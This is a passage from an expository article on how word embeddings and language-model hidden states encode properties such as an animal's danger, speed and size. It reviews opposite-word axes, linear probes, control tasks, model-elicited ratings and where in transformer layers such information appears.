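Danger was one of the method's successes, with significant correlations in all six categories Grand and colleagues tested, from 0.38 for sports to 0.79 for weather phenomena. Speed was tested only for animals and sports, and neither correlation was significant. The correlation for sports was just 0.03, but there was weak evidence of one for animals, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.58. The P value for animals was 0.124 after correction for 52 tests, but would have been about 0.02 had it been the only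 test. The GloVe results therefore support the claim that tigers and rattlesnakes are alike in danger much better than the claim that they differ in speed.

The strangest result in the table is that the word vectors predict ratings of animals' size well but ratings of their weight poorly. Large animals are heavy, and people surely place whales and mice at opposite ends of both scales, so the size axis would almost certainly have predicted the weight ratings better than the weight axis did. This suggests that the problem is the words used to define the weight axis. Grand and colleagues list "heavy", "fat" and "thick" for one end and "light", "skinny" and "thin" for the other. "Fat" and "skinny" mostly distinguish individuals of the same species, and "light" can also mean illumination. The vectors probably do contain information about weight that the axis built from these six words doesn't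 capture. The same may be true of speed, but the table has no closely related, well-predicted property to compare it with.

A good result can also depend partly on the words chosen for the ends of the axis. The wetness axis ran from "dry", "country" and "land" to "wet", "water" and "ocean". Four of these six words name places or what fills them, so the axis probably separates sea animals from land animals. The raters saw the same words on their sliders, so they may well have rated the animals by habitat too. If so, the correlation of 0.79 is better evidence that GloVe encodes where animals live than that it encodes how wet they are.

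Grand and colleagues also tested whether the subtraction is necessary. They repeated all the tests using only one end of each scale. For example, they projected the nouns onto the average of "large", "big" and "huge" without subtracting the small words. The median correlation fell from 0.47 to 0.06. Even when they picked whichever end fit the ratings better in each test, which gives the one-ended method an unfair advantage, it did worse than subtraction. Measuring each noun's distance from one end did worse still. In the 2018 version, the median was 0.18 for the end that meant "more" of a property and 0 for the end that meant "less".

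### Extreme items

A few nouns might be responsible for these correlations. "Whale" may often occur near "huge", and "mouse" near "tiny". If so, the size axis could place those two correctly, order the animals in between no better than chance, and still produce a high correlation, because extreme points have a large influence on r.

Grand and colleagues raised this objection and tested it on the 32 significant combinations. They removed the nouns with the highest and lowest average ratings, recomputed both measures, and repeated this until they had removed ten nouns. That is a fifth of a typical category and almost a third of the animals. The median correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47, and the share of pairs in the right order fell from 73% to 66%.

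Some drop was to be expected, because people also find the remaining nouns harder to tell apart. The raters' agreement with one another fell from 0.95 to 0.90. A regression found no significant difference between the two declines, so Grand and colleagues attribute the lower correlation to the harder items. That result doesn't prove the declines were equal, and the correlation fell by 0.14 while agreement fell by 0.05. But if a handful of extreme nouns had produced the whole result, the correlation should have collapsed without them, and it was still 0.47.

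The analysis leaves out the 20 tests that had failed, including speed. It also shows more about the middle of a scale than about its ends, so it doesn't establish whether an axis can rank the deadliest animals correctly, which matters when comparing a tiger with a rattlesnake.

Individual errors can be large even when the overall correlation is good. *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments* (Erk and Apidianaki, 2024) shows how an opposite-word axis for size ranked 13 of the animals. The axis placed the mammoth first and the whale second, while humans ranked them the other way round. The mammoth's score was far too high, perhaps because "mammoth" is also an adjective for anything gigantic. The ant came third, ahead of the seal and the dog.

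### Other embeddings

After testing GloVe, Grand and colleagues repeated the 52 tests with four other methods of making word vectors. Like GloVe, word2vec and FastText store one fixed vector per word. The other two, ELMo and BERT, are early language models that compute a different vector for each occurrence of a word.

| Vectors | Median r | Median share of pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
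| GloVe | 0.47 | 65% |
| BERT | 0.42 | 65% |
| FastText | 0.41 | 64% |
| word2vec | 0.33 | 62% |
| ELMo | 0.26 | 59% |

All five models recover some information about these properties, so the effect doesn't depend on the details of GloVe. The order of the top three is uncertain because their 95% intervals overlap heavily. ELMo may have scored lower because it gave very similar vectors to all the words in a category, which leaves little difference between a tiger and a hare for any axis to detect.

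BERT is a transformer and far more capable than GloVe, yet its vectors did no better here. Context helps little when the task is to rate a word in isolation. There is also no standard way to combine BERT's many vectors for "tiger" into one. Erk and Apidianaki, for example, collected ten sentences per word and averaged the vectors from the top four layers. Their BERT and GloVe axes, when built from opposite words alone, both put 64% of pairs in the right order. Kozlowski and colleagues report that the method also works on the embedding matrices of newer models, with correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for Google's Gemma 3.

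### Choosing better words, or doing without them

Grand and colleagues picked their opposite words by intuition, as most researchers do. Neu, Dillon and Erk object in *Rating-based property axes* that researchers have no agreed method for finding such words and rarely compare one set with another. The axis can also depend on how common the words are and on the social and cultural biases of whoever chose them.

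Erk and Apidianaki describe two checks that need no human ratings. One projects the whole vocabulary onto the axis and tests whether the two sets of opposite words end up far apart. The other leaves out one word at a time, builds the axis from the rest, and tests whether the missing word lands nearer its own end. These checks should catch a word that doesn't fit, such as "gradual", but they can't show that an axis measures the intended property. An axis built from "water" and "ocean" against "country" and "land" would probably pass both checks even though it measures habitat.

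Another remedy is to use more pairs. Kozlowski and colleagues average the differences from ten pairs per scale, after dividing each difference by its length so that every pair counts equally. They checked their axes against a survey by Boutyline and Johnston, in which 1,750 people in the United States rated 360 words on 40 scales, averaging 24 ratings per word on each scale. This is a broader test than checking one category at a time. But Kozlowski and colleagues had to drop some scales, such as deserving–undeserving, because they could not find enough good pairs of opposites.

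Erk and Apidianaki's own method corrects the axis with human ratings. They look for a direction that stays close to the axis from the opposite words and along which the projections of the rated words match their ratings. They also include the opposite words in the calculation as extra examples with extreme ratings. Ratings alone are not enough, because a category has at most 50 rated nouns and a GloVe vector has 300 coordinates, so there are many more weights to set than ratings to match. When Erk and Apidianaki fitted axes to the ratings alone, they found a perfect fit every time, even after shuffling the ratings at random among the words. On words left out of the fitting, these axes put 54% of pairs in the right order, barely better than guessing.

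Combining ratings with opposite words appears to work far better than using opposite words alone. The average score rose from 64% to 80% for GloVe and from 64% to 71% for BERT. The score for animals by danger rose from 70% to 84%, and for sports by speed from 46% to 78%. The gains were largest where opposite words alone had scored lowest, which suggests that the vectors already contained the property but the opposite words had failed to capture it.

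However, the way Erk and Apidianaki count pairs makes these gains look larger than they are. Their score includes pairs made up of one new word and one word used in the fitting. With 34 animals and a fifth of them held out, about nine in ten of the scored pairs are of this mixed kind. An axis that put the old animals in the correct order and every new one exactly in the middle would get 75% of the mixed pairs right on average, even though it had no information about the new animals. It would get all the mixed pairs right for a new animal that belongs in the middle, and half of them right for one that belongs at either end.

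Compared with that figure, 78% for the speed of sports is unimpressive. The predicted ratings are also only modestly accurate. Their error averages 0.7 for the combined GloVe axes, while giving every word the average rating would produce an error of about 1.

Neu and colleagues measured how large the gain is. Using GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and news text, they scored both methods on the data from Grand and colleagues, once with the mixed pairs and once with pairs of new words only.

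| Axis built from | New words only | Mixed pairs included |
|---|---|---|
| opposite words | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| opposite words and ratings | 70.1% | 77.9% |
| ranked ratings, no opposite words | 70.3% | 79.7% |

Adding ratings improves the axis by about seven percentage points on new words alone, rather than 15. This modest improvement leaves open whether results for speed are poor because of the words people chose for it or because the vectors contain little about it.

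The last row of the table is Neu and colleagues' own method, which drops the opposite words altogether. It ignores the exact ratings and uses only their order. Take a pair such as the tiger and the hare, in which people rated the tiger as more dangerous. If the tiger's projection is higher than the hare's by at least a set margin, the pair adds nothing to the error. Otherwise it adds the amount by which the gap falls short:

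error = max(0, margin − tiger's projection + hare's projection).

The method then looks for the direction with the smallest total error over many such pairs. With about 50 rated nouns, it performs only as well as the axes that combine opposite words and ratings. More ratings help a lot. On a set of 1,200 nouns that people had rated for qualities such as being alive or likely to move, it put 78% of pairs of new words in the right order, while Erk and Apidianaki's method without opposite words got 52% right.

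## Trained probes and which properties they recover

An axis built from badly chosen opposite words can miss a property that the vectors contain. A probe avoids this by learning from examples. The researcher collects words for dangerous and harmless things, labels each one, and trains a small model to predict the label from the word's vector.

### How a linear probe works

A linear probe gives a vector x the score

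s = w · x + b

and turns the score into a probability that the thing is dangerous:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

The list w has one weight per coordinate, and b is a single number that shifts all the scores. Training adjusts both until p is close to 1 for the dangerous examples and close to 0 for the harmless ones. This method is called logistic regression. With w = (2, 2, 1)/3 and b = 0, the invented vectors for tiger and rattlesnake both score 6, which gives p = 0.998, while those for hare and manatee both score −6, which gives p = 0.002.

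The vectors with a score of 0 form a flat boundary between "dangerous" and "harmless", and w is perpendicular to it. A trained probe therefore also gives a direction. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) uses the directions of separately trained probes to study how concepts relate, and criticises earlier work for reporting only probe accuracy.

If the labels are ratings, the score s can predict the rating itself. To avoid the perfect but meaningless fits that Erk and Apidianaki got from ratings alone, researchers can use ridge regression, which minimises

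Σ (rating − s)² + α|w|²,

where the second term penalises large weights and the researcher chooses α.

An even simpler probe subtracts the average vector of the harmless examples from that of the dangerous ones. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) uses this method, called mass-mean probing, because it needs little data and few assumptions. The tiger and the rattlesnake average (4, 4, 2), and the hare and the manatee average (−4, −4, −2). The difference, (8, 8, 4), points exactly in the danger direction. Speed and size cancel because each group has one fast and one slow animal, and one large and one small.

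A probe trained on less balanced examples can rely on the wrong coordinates, because training can settle on any combination that predicts the labels. An opposite-word axis avoids this error because it is computed without labels for which animals are dangerous. If the only examples were the tiger, the rattlesnake and the hare, the probe could put all its weight on the third coordinate, and would then classify the manatee as dangerous.

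### Learning the category instead of the property

If most of the dangerous examples are predators or weapons, a probe can also score well by recognising those categories rather than danger itself. Three animals are enough to distinguish several of these possibilities. One is the grass snake, which preys on frogs but is harmless to people.

| What the probe has learned | Tiger | Rattlesnake | Grass snake |
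|---|---|---|---|
| dangerous | yes | yes | no |
| predator | yes | yes | yes |
| big cat | yes | no | no |
| snake | no | yes | yes |
| venomous | no | yes | no |

All three animals are necessary. Without the grass snake, "predator" would give the same answers as "dangerous". Without the rattlesnake, "big cat" would give the same answers as "dangerous", and without the tiger, "venomous" would too.

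To see how the choice of examples affects a probe, we can add a fourth coordinate to the invented vectors, 10 for snakes and 0 for other animals. The rattlesnake becomes (1, 7, 2, 10), and a harmless, slow, small grass snake is (−7, −1, −2, 10). The rattlesnake's cosine similarity is now 0.53 with the grass snake and 0.20 with the tiger, so whole-vector similarity groups the snakes together. But the direction (2, 2, 1, 0)/3 still gives the right danger scores.

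A mass-mean probe trained with the rattlesnake as the only dangerous example and the hare and the manatee as the harmless ones has the direction (5, 11, 4, 10), which gives a large weight to being a snake. The harmless grass snake therefore scores 46, almost as high as the tiger's 54 and far above the −72 of the hare and the manatee. Adding the grass snake to the training set as a harmless example from the rattlesnake's own category removes most of this error. The weight on the snake coordinate falls from 10 to 6.7, the tiger's score rises to 60, and the grass snake's falls to 7.

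### Kitchen knives and zebras

Sommerauer and Fokkens (2018), in *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not*, built a dataset with this problem in mind. They started from an existing collection of 638 concepts for which volunteers had listed properties. Such lists don't reliably show which properties a concept lacks. For example, the volunteers described a falcon as a bird but not as an animal, presumably because that seemed too obvious to mention.

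Sommerauer and Fokkens first added examples by logical inference, such as labeling foods as not having wheels. Many of the resulting negative examples were too easy, because a probe can separate cars from bananas without using any information about wheels. The researchers therefore looked for words whose vectors were close to those of the positive examples, and asked crowd workers whether the property applied, with yes, mostly, possibly and no as the options. They kept the clear cases and checked the disagreements by hand.

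Sommerauer and Fokkens used 300-dimensional word2vec vectors. They trained a logistic regression probe on all the words but one, tested it on the remaining word, and repeated this for every word. For comparison, they averaged the vectors of the positive examples and classified the words nearest to this average as having the property. They tried between 100 and 1,000 neighbours and reported the best result. If the probe does well where the neighbour method does badly, the vectors probably encode the property itself and not just an overall resemblance between the things that have it.

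They scored both methods with F1, which combines the share of a method's "yes" answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1. The last column below shows the F1 score a method would get by answering "yes" every time, calculated from the numbers of examples.

| Property | Examples with / without it | Neighbours | Probe | Always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dangerous | 177 / 104 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
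| dangerous (crowd-judged words only) | 131 / 84 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| kills | 101 / 69 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| has wheels | 79 / 349 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| made of wood | 87 / 282 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| black | 42 / 89 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| red | 29 / 80 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| yellow | 24 / 68 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

Sommerauer and Fokkens predicted that text would reveal whether a thing is dangerous, which affects how people deal with it, but not its colour, which usually doesn't. The scores for "dangerous", "red" and "yellow" fit this prediction, as do some of the individual answers. The neighbours method found mostly weapons and no dangerous animals, while the probes labelled the rhinoceros dangerous and the giraffe and the zebra not. The probes also labelled cocaine and hepatitis C dangerous, although these have little in common with a rhinoceros.

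But the scores of 0.88 for danger and 0.47 for yellow exaggerate the difference between the two properties, because most words in the danger set name dangerous things and always answering "yes" already scores 0.77. The danger probe covers about half of the distance from its always-"yes" score to a perfect score, compared with a tenth for yellow and a sixth for red. A small neural network, which can combine coordinates in more complicated ways, raised the yellow score to 0.64 and left danger at 0.88. The data include only 24 yellow things, too few to support a firm claim that the vectors lack colour.

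The neighbours method is also a weak baseline. On danger, it scores lower than answering "yes" for every word, probably because dangerous things are so varied that many fall outside the nearest 1,000 words in a very large vocabulary. Sommerauer and Fokkens suggest that future work use a fairer baseline, a classifier whose only input is a word's similarity to the average vector.

The results for "black" and "made of wood" contradicted the prediction, and Sommerauer and Fokkens attribute this to the category problem. Many of the non-wooden things in the wood set are animals and food, so a probe can do well by recognising those. The result for danger was more robust. Its score fell only from 0.88 to 0.86 on the words that crowd workers had judged, which cover the categories more evenly.

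A probe could still achieve that result by learning a list of categories, such as weapons, drugs and large wild animals. Leaving out one word at a time doesn't rule this out, because other weapons and drugs remain in the training set. A harder test would be to train the probe only on weapons and drugs, then apply it to the tiger, the rattlesnake and the grass snake. The 2026 study of grammaticality takes a similar approach, requiring a probe to work on new kinds of grammatical error and to fail on properties that merely tend to accompany grammaticality. Likewise, a danger probe trained on weapons should work on animals but should not predict their size.

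Sommerauer and Fokkens tested "fast" only in a first experiment, which counted a property as absent if volunteers hadn't listed it. The probe scored 0.31 for "fast" and 0.57 for "dangerous", while the neural network scored 0.48 for "fast". As with opposite words, the probe recovered danger better than speed. But volunteers are unlikely to have listed "fast" for every fast thing, so some of the probe's apparent errors may have been correct.

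### Control tasks

Because a probe is itself trained, a high score might reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the vectors encode. The vectors might only identify each word, with the probe memorising its label.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much probes can memorise. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels, which it kept wherever it occurred. "Tiger" might get label 17 and "rattlesnake" label 3. These labels follow no linguistic pattern, so a probe has to learn them word by word. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

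| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, but it memorised far more of the random labels. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, although the linear probe also got 71% of the random labels right. Hewitt and Liang argue that a probe's accuracy depends on its own ability to learn the task as well as on the representations it is given.

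*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes low selectivity to mean that one cannot tell what the probe has used. The vectors may still encode the property.

A control task adds little if the probe is trained on embeddings and tested on new animals. The rattlesnake's random label doesn't help predict the tiger's, so every probe will do no better than chance on the control task. With hidden states, a probe can again memorise labels, because "tiger" has a different hidden state in every sentence and a random split of the sentences puts the same animals in both training and testing. The simplest remedy is to keep all the sentences about an animal on the same side of the split.

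For ratings, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the correct values among the examples, trains a probe on the result, and computes

error reduction = 1 − (error on the real values / error on the shuffled values).

If a probe misses people's danger ratings by 12 points on average, and the same kind of probe misses shuffled ratings by 20, the error reduction is 0.4.

Ordinary shuffling doesn't solve the category problem, however, because it also breaks the link between predators and danger. A probe that has learned only to identify predators will still easily score higher than its control. A stricter control shuffles the labels within each category. The rattlesnake may swap labels with the grass snake, and the tiger with another cat, but the share of dangerous animals in each category stays the same. A probe trained on these shuffled labels can still learn which categories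 are mostly dangerous. If the probe trained on the real labels scores no higher, it has probably learned only this category information.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control of this kind. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to success when a researcher transplants them. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes score higher than this control. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average margin is 0.284 on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1.

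*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks, that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. Its method, which gives the model the task in a prompt, got 74% of random part-of-speech labels right. By the usual measure, that would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. When a word is easy to identify from its vector, any labelling of words is easier to learn, including a random one, so the control task score depends on the vectors as well as the probe.

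Even with control tasks, testing whether the model uses what a probe finds requires an intervention, because selectivity compares two probes and does not measure the model's output.

### Groups, and order within groups

The category problem affects some of the best-known results about language models. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) reported that linear probes on Llama 2's hidden states could predict where places are and when historical figures died, and took this as evidence that the model represents the real world. Barenholtz (2026) repeated the analysis in *World Properties without World Models* to find out how much of the probes' success came from sorting places into countries and people into centuries.

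The probes on Llama 2 accounted for 88% of the variation in both latitude and longitude. But assigning each place the average location of places in its country accounted for 96% and 97%. Within countries, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the true positions was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. For year of death, the correlation within centuries was 0.12. When Barenholtz left out a whole continent during training, the predictions for that continent were worse than giving every place there the same average position.

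The hidden states contain finer information than the low correlations within countries suggest. Barenholtz removed everything in them that a place's country could linearly predict, then trained new probes on the remainder. These reached correlations of 0.55 and 0.53 within countries. The first probes apparently relied mainly on the country because it explained so much of the variation. A danger probe trained on all animals could likewise fail to rank the rattlesnake above the grass snake even if their vectors differ in danger. Training a probe on how each snake differs from the average snake would be a better test.

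Barenholtz also tried the same probes on GloVe vectors, which involve no layers and no context. The probes accounted for 47% of the variation in latitude and 53% in longitude. In another test, word2vec and similar vectors, averaged over all the words of a story, identified which of twelve emotions a character felt 41–51% of the time, although the stories never named the emotion. The same indirect clues that let a model learn about danger despite reporting bias also let a probe detect danger in text without the word "dangerous". Since GloVe already encodes danger, a successful danger probe on a hidden state doesn't show that the model's layers have added anything.

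Hidden states can contain more than surface clues from a request's wording. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes probes that predict which capabilities a request calls for, and tests them on 220 requests with misleading wording. The probes on Llama 3.1 8B scored 94% on ordinary requests and 60% on the misleading ones, while classifiers that saw only the text fell from about 85% to below 40%. The probes evidently relied partly on surface clues, but the hidden states also contained information that the text classifiers missed.

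### Ratings from the models themselves

Several recent studies cover far more properties than these probes do, but they use ratings that models give when asked, which are only indirect evidence about the vectors.

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of sensory with other properties. The researchers had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini rate about 4,400 words on 18 scales. Seven scales covered properties such as pleasantness, emotional arousal and size. Six covered how strongly people experience a thing through a particular sense, and five covered how strongly they experience it through actions with a particular body part. The models initially produced objections that they had no body, so the researchers changed the question to what "human beings" experience.

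Xu and colleagues then checked whether a model agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with one another. They found no evidence that the model did worse in 16 of 28 comparisons on the first group of scales, 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on actions. GPT-4 accounted for all six of those on the senses and actions. Its ratings also tracked people's average ratings for touch and for actions with the hand and arm, though less closely than for pleasantness (correlations of 0.76, 0.66 and 0.93, respectively).

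GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, and it improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely tied to vision. Training on images may explain this pattern, but the two models also differ in many other ways.

None of the 18 scales measures danger or speed. Pleasantness and arousal come closest to danger, and size is classed as non-sensory. The leg and foot scale measures how much people experience a thing by using their own legs and feet, which has little to do with how fast an animal runs. The weak results for actions are therefore no reason to expect that models lack information about animals' speed.

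In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) had five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, use ten scales to rate 766 words from stories told in Mandarin. They compared the ratings with those of 20 people, and used both sets to predict how closely listeners' brain activity followed the speaker's. Larger models came closer to people, but the largest differences were in animacy, emotion and socialness, not in perception or movement. In the study by Xu and colleagues, by contrast, emotion was among the models' strengths. The two studies differ in language, scales and method, so it is probably too simple to say that models miss sensory properties and capture other properties.

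The form of the question also affects which properties appear in a model's answers. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports that 21 models rate the bodily and emotional side of concepts much as people do, but rely on it differently when they list a concept's properties freely. The study also found structure related to these properties in the hidden states of two versions of Google's Gemma 3. A model can therefore encode a property but rarely mention it unprompted.

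### Odd one out

All these studies choose the properties in advance. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, instead let them emerge from choices. They gave GPT-3.5 descriptions of three objects at a time, drawn from a set of 1,854, and asked which was the odd one out. After 4.7 million such choices, they looked for a short list of numbers for each object that would predict the answers. The probability that objects i and j form the matching pair, leaving k as the odd one out, is

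exp(x_i · x_j) / [exp(x_i · x_j) + exp(x_i · x_k) + exp(x_j · x_k)].

In an example with two invented dimensions, danger and being a mammal, the tiger is (1, 1), the rattlesnake (1, 0) and the hare (0, 1). The tiger shares one property with each of the other animals, which share none with each other. Under the formula, the rattlesnake and the hare are each the odd one out 42% of the time, and the tiger 16%.

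The method allows no negative numbers and favours zeros, so each dimension measures how much of a property an object has. This makes the dimensions easier to interpret than the coordinates of an embedding. Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions and named each one based on the objects that scored highest on it. The objects' scores on these dimensions predicted 56.7% of GPT-3.5's choices on new triplets. Guessing at random would predict 33.3%, and the most any method could predict is about 65%, because the model's choices are inconsistent.

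GPT-3.5 has a "danger/harm" dimension separate from its "weapon-related" and "wild animal-related" dimensions. This is some evidence that danger affects the model's choices separately from the two categories most likely to be confused with it. In people's choices, weapons and danger formed a single dimension. GPT-3.5 has dimensions for transport and for moving vehicles, but none for speed. However, the names of the dimensions are matters of judgement. When Du and colleagues asked a Gemini model to name the danger dimension, it suggested "death/suffering", which is closer to lethality.

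People's choices also produced dimensions for red, black, white and other colours, while GPT-3.5's produced none. This resembles the low scores for red and yellow in word2vec. However, the comparison between people and GPT-3.5 is uneven, because people saw photographs and GPT-3.5 read short definitions, which may not mention colour. Du and colleagues found that more detailed descriptions of the images brought the model's choices closer to people's.

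The 66 numbers summarise the model's answers and are not its own vectors, which OpenAI does not publish. Llama 3.1's hidden states are open to researchers, so Du and colleagues could measure similarities among 48 objects both from the model's choices and from the cosine similarity of its hidden states. The two sets of similarities correlated at 0.55. A "danger/harm" dimension in a model's choices therefore doesn't guarantee a matching direction in its hidden states.

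## Where in a language model's layers a property appears

A danger probe may succeed on some of a model's layers and fail on others. This can happen when the tokenizer splits a rare word, such as "rattlesnake" in "The rattlesnake is", into pieces, often at places unrelated to its meaning. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) give the example of "unhappiness" split into "un", "h" and "appiness".

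If a tokenizer splits "rattlesnake" into "rattles" and "nake", the embedding matrix has no row for the animal. The row for "rattles" is also used in sentences about rattling windows, and "nake" means nothing by itself. Neither row can hold the lethality of rattlesnakes, so the model has to combine the two tokens before anything about the animal can appear in a hidden state.

### What attention and the feed-forward network do

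Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network, and each adds a vector to the hidden state:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output.

Only attention moves information between tokens. At "nake", it assigns a weight to "nake" and every earlier token, then adds up transformed copies of their hidden states, scaled by those weights. A layer has several attention heads, which do this in parallel with different weights. Later tokens get no weight, so "is" can't affect the hidden states of "rattlesnake".

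The feed-forward network processes each token separately. It computes thousands of weighted sums of the hidden state and applies a nonlinear function to each, such as replacing negative values with zero. It then multiplies each result by a corresponding vector stored in its weights and adds up the scaled vectors.

For example, let r be 1 if attention has brought in information about a preceding "rattles" and 0 otherwise, and let n be 1 if the current token is "nake" and 0 otherwise. One unit of the network could compute max(0, r + n − 1), multiply the invented rattlesnake vector (1, 7, 2) by the result, and add the product. It would then add the vector only when both fragments are present. Without the nonlinear step, each fragment would have to contribute a fixed share, so "rattles" would add a little danger even in a sentence about a window. Real models spread this computation over many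 units and several layers.

### Putting a split word back together

Kaplan and colleagues tested whether Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, forms whole words at their last token. Words like "unhappiness" have no embedding of their own to compare with the hidden states, so the researchers used the model to decode them. They inserted the hidden state of a word's last token in place of X in the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)". The model wrote out the full word in 64% of cases when the hidden states came from layers 5 to 7. For 23% of the words, no layer's hidden state produced the full word.

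They also split the names of countries in two and asked the model for the capitals. It got 88% right. The feed-forward output matched the country's name in only about 5% of the layers, but removing those outputs lowered accuracy to 41%. Removing the same number of outputs at random lowered it to 74%.

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) separated the roles of attention and the feed-forward network by comparing words that share a fragment. They split words that normally have a single token, then measured the cosine similarity between the last fragment's hidden state in layer 30 and that of the intact word. The similarity was 0.91 for "poor", split into "po" and "or", but only 0.48 for "error", split into "err" and "or". Since both words end in "or", the difference has to come from the earlier fragment, through attention.

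The researchers then copied the attention output at the last fragment from successful words into failed ones. In the model's second layer, this moved the failed word's hidden state 53% of the way towards the successful word's. For pairs that share their first fragment, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output moved the hidden state 1% of the way, and copying the feed-forward output moved it 53%. So attention brings over the earlier fragment, and the feed-forward network combines it with the current one.

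Busigin and Pinter found this division of labour in all twelve models they tested. In models with rotary position encoding, including Llama 2, most of this processing took place within one to five layers. In models that instead learn a vector for each position in the text, it took five to ten layers.

Kaplan and colleagues think the feed-forward network retrieves the word from an internal lexicon. Busigin and Pinter argue against an all-or-nothing lookup because the similarity rose smoothly, from 0.78 to 0.95, as they scaled the network's output from zero to its normal size. But any lookup would have happened before the scaling, so a lookup could produce the same smooth curve.

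Models sometimes fail to combine a word's tokens into a representation of the whole word. When "advanced" was split into "advance" and "d", Llama 2 predicted continuations such as "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had started "draft" or "diet". If the same happened to "rattlesnake", a danger probe on its last token would measure only a fragment of the word.

Busigin and Pinter's method needs words that also exist as single tokens, so it can't test words that the tokenizer always splits. Kaplan and colleagues did test such words, but a hidden state from which a model can reproduce "rattlesnake" doesn't necessarily encode how dangerous the animal is.

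### Adding attributes and extracting one

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known account of how attributes get into word vectors. The study tested GPT-2 and GPT-J, both now old, on about 1,200 factual prompts each. It used only prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", followed by "Apple".

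They blocked the prompt's last token ("by") from attending to chosen words over several neighbouring layers, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, to see when information reaches the end of the prompt. They also set the attention or feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token ("Music") to zero for ten layers in a row, to see which of these builds up the model's representation of the subject.

| What the researchers disabled | Effect |
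|---|---|
| attention from the last token to the subject, middle to upper layers | probability of the right answer falls by up to 60% |
| attention from the last token to the other words, somewhat earlier layers | probability falls by 35–45% |
| early feed-forward outputs at the subject (GPT-2) | share of related words falls by about 88% |
| attention outputs at the subject (GPT-2) | share of related words falls by less than 30% |

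The "share of related words" measures how much information about the subject a hidden state contains. Geva and colleagues multiplied the hidden state by the output matrix, as if it came from the last layer, and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. The share is the percentage of these tokens that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, ignoring common words. At the subject's last token, it rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For the average of the subject's embeddings, it was 4% in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J. Averaging the embeddings of "rattles" and "nake" would therefore be a poor way to get a vector for the rattlesnake.

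This measure counts associations whether or not they are true. GPT-2's list for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, includes "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The measure also gives little information about degree. For example, a high score for "venom" at "rattlesnake" would not place the animal on a scale from safe to dangerous.

The subject's hidden state contains many attributes, but only one of them answers a given prompt. In 68% of the prompts given to GPT-2, the attention output at the last token ranked the right answer first in at least one layer. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state at that layer, so attention does more than copy the strongest association. When attention to the subject was blocked, the share of prompts with the right answer ranked first fell to 30%.

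In a prompt like "The rattlesnake kills its prey with", the early feed-forward networks would add information about venom, deserts and much else at "rattlesnake", and later attention would bring "venom" to the last token. The prompt "The rattlesnake is" doesn't require any particular attribute, but the hidden state may still encode the animal's danger.

Later work confirms the general pattern but not all the details. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, ran similar tests on 17 models. Early feed-forward networks again mattered most in GPT and Llama models, but early attention mattered more in Qwen models. Their DeepSeek model behaved like Qwen, but this adds little evidence because it is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further. The results also depended on the method. In the Qwen and DeepSeek models, early attention stood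 out when the researchers corrupted the subject and then restored single outputs, and when they set outputs to zero, but replacing the early attention outputs with corrupted ones made little difference.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, measured how many layers of processing the subject needs. For 2,000 prompts per model, they froze the subject's hidden state at one layer, reused it in all later layers, and looked for the earliest layer at which the answer stayed correct. This layer averaged 4.6 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B.

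An early layer here shows that the subject's position needs no further processing. The attribute may not be readable there yet, because attention heads in later layers could still turn the name into an attribute. Geva and colleagues found heads whose weights link the subject to the answer in 30% of GPT-2's extractions and 39% of GPT-J's.

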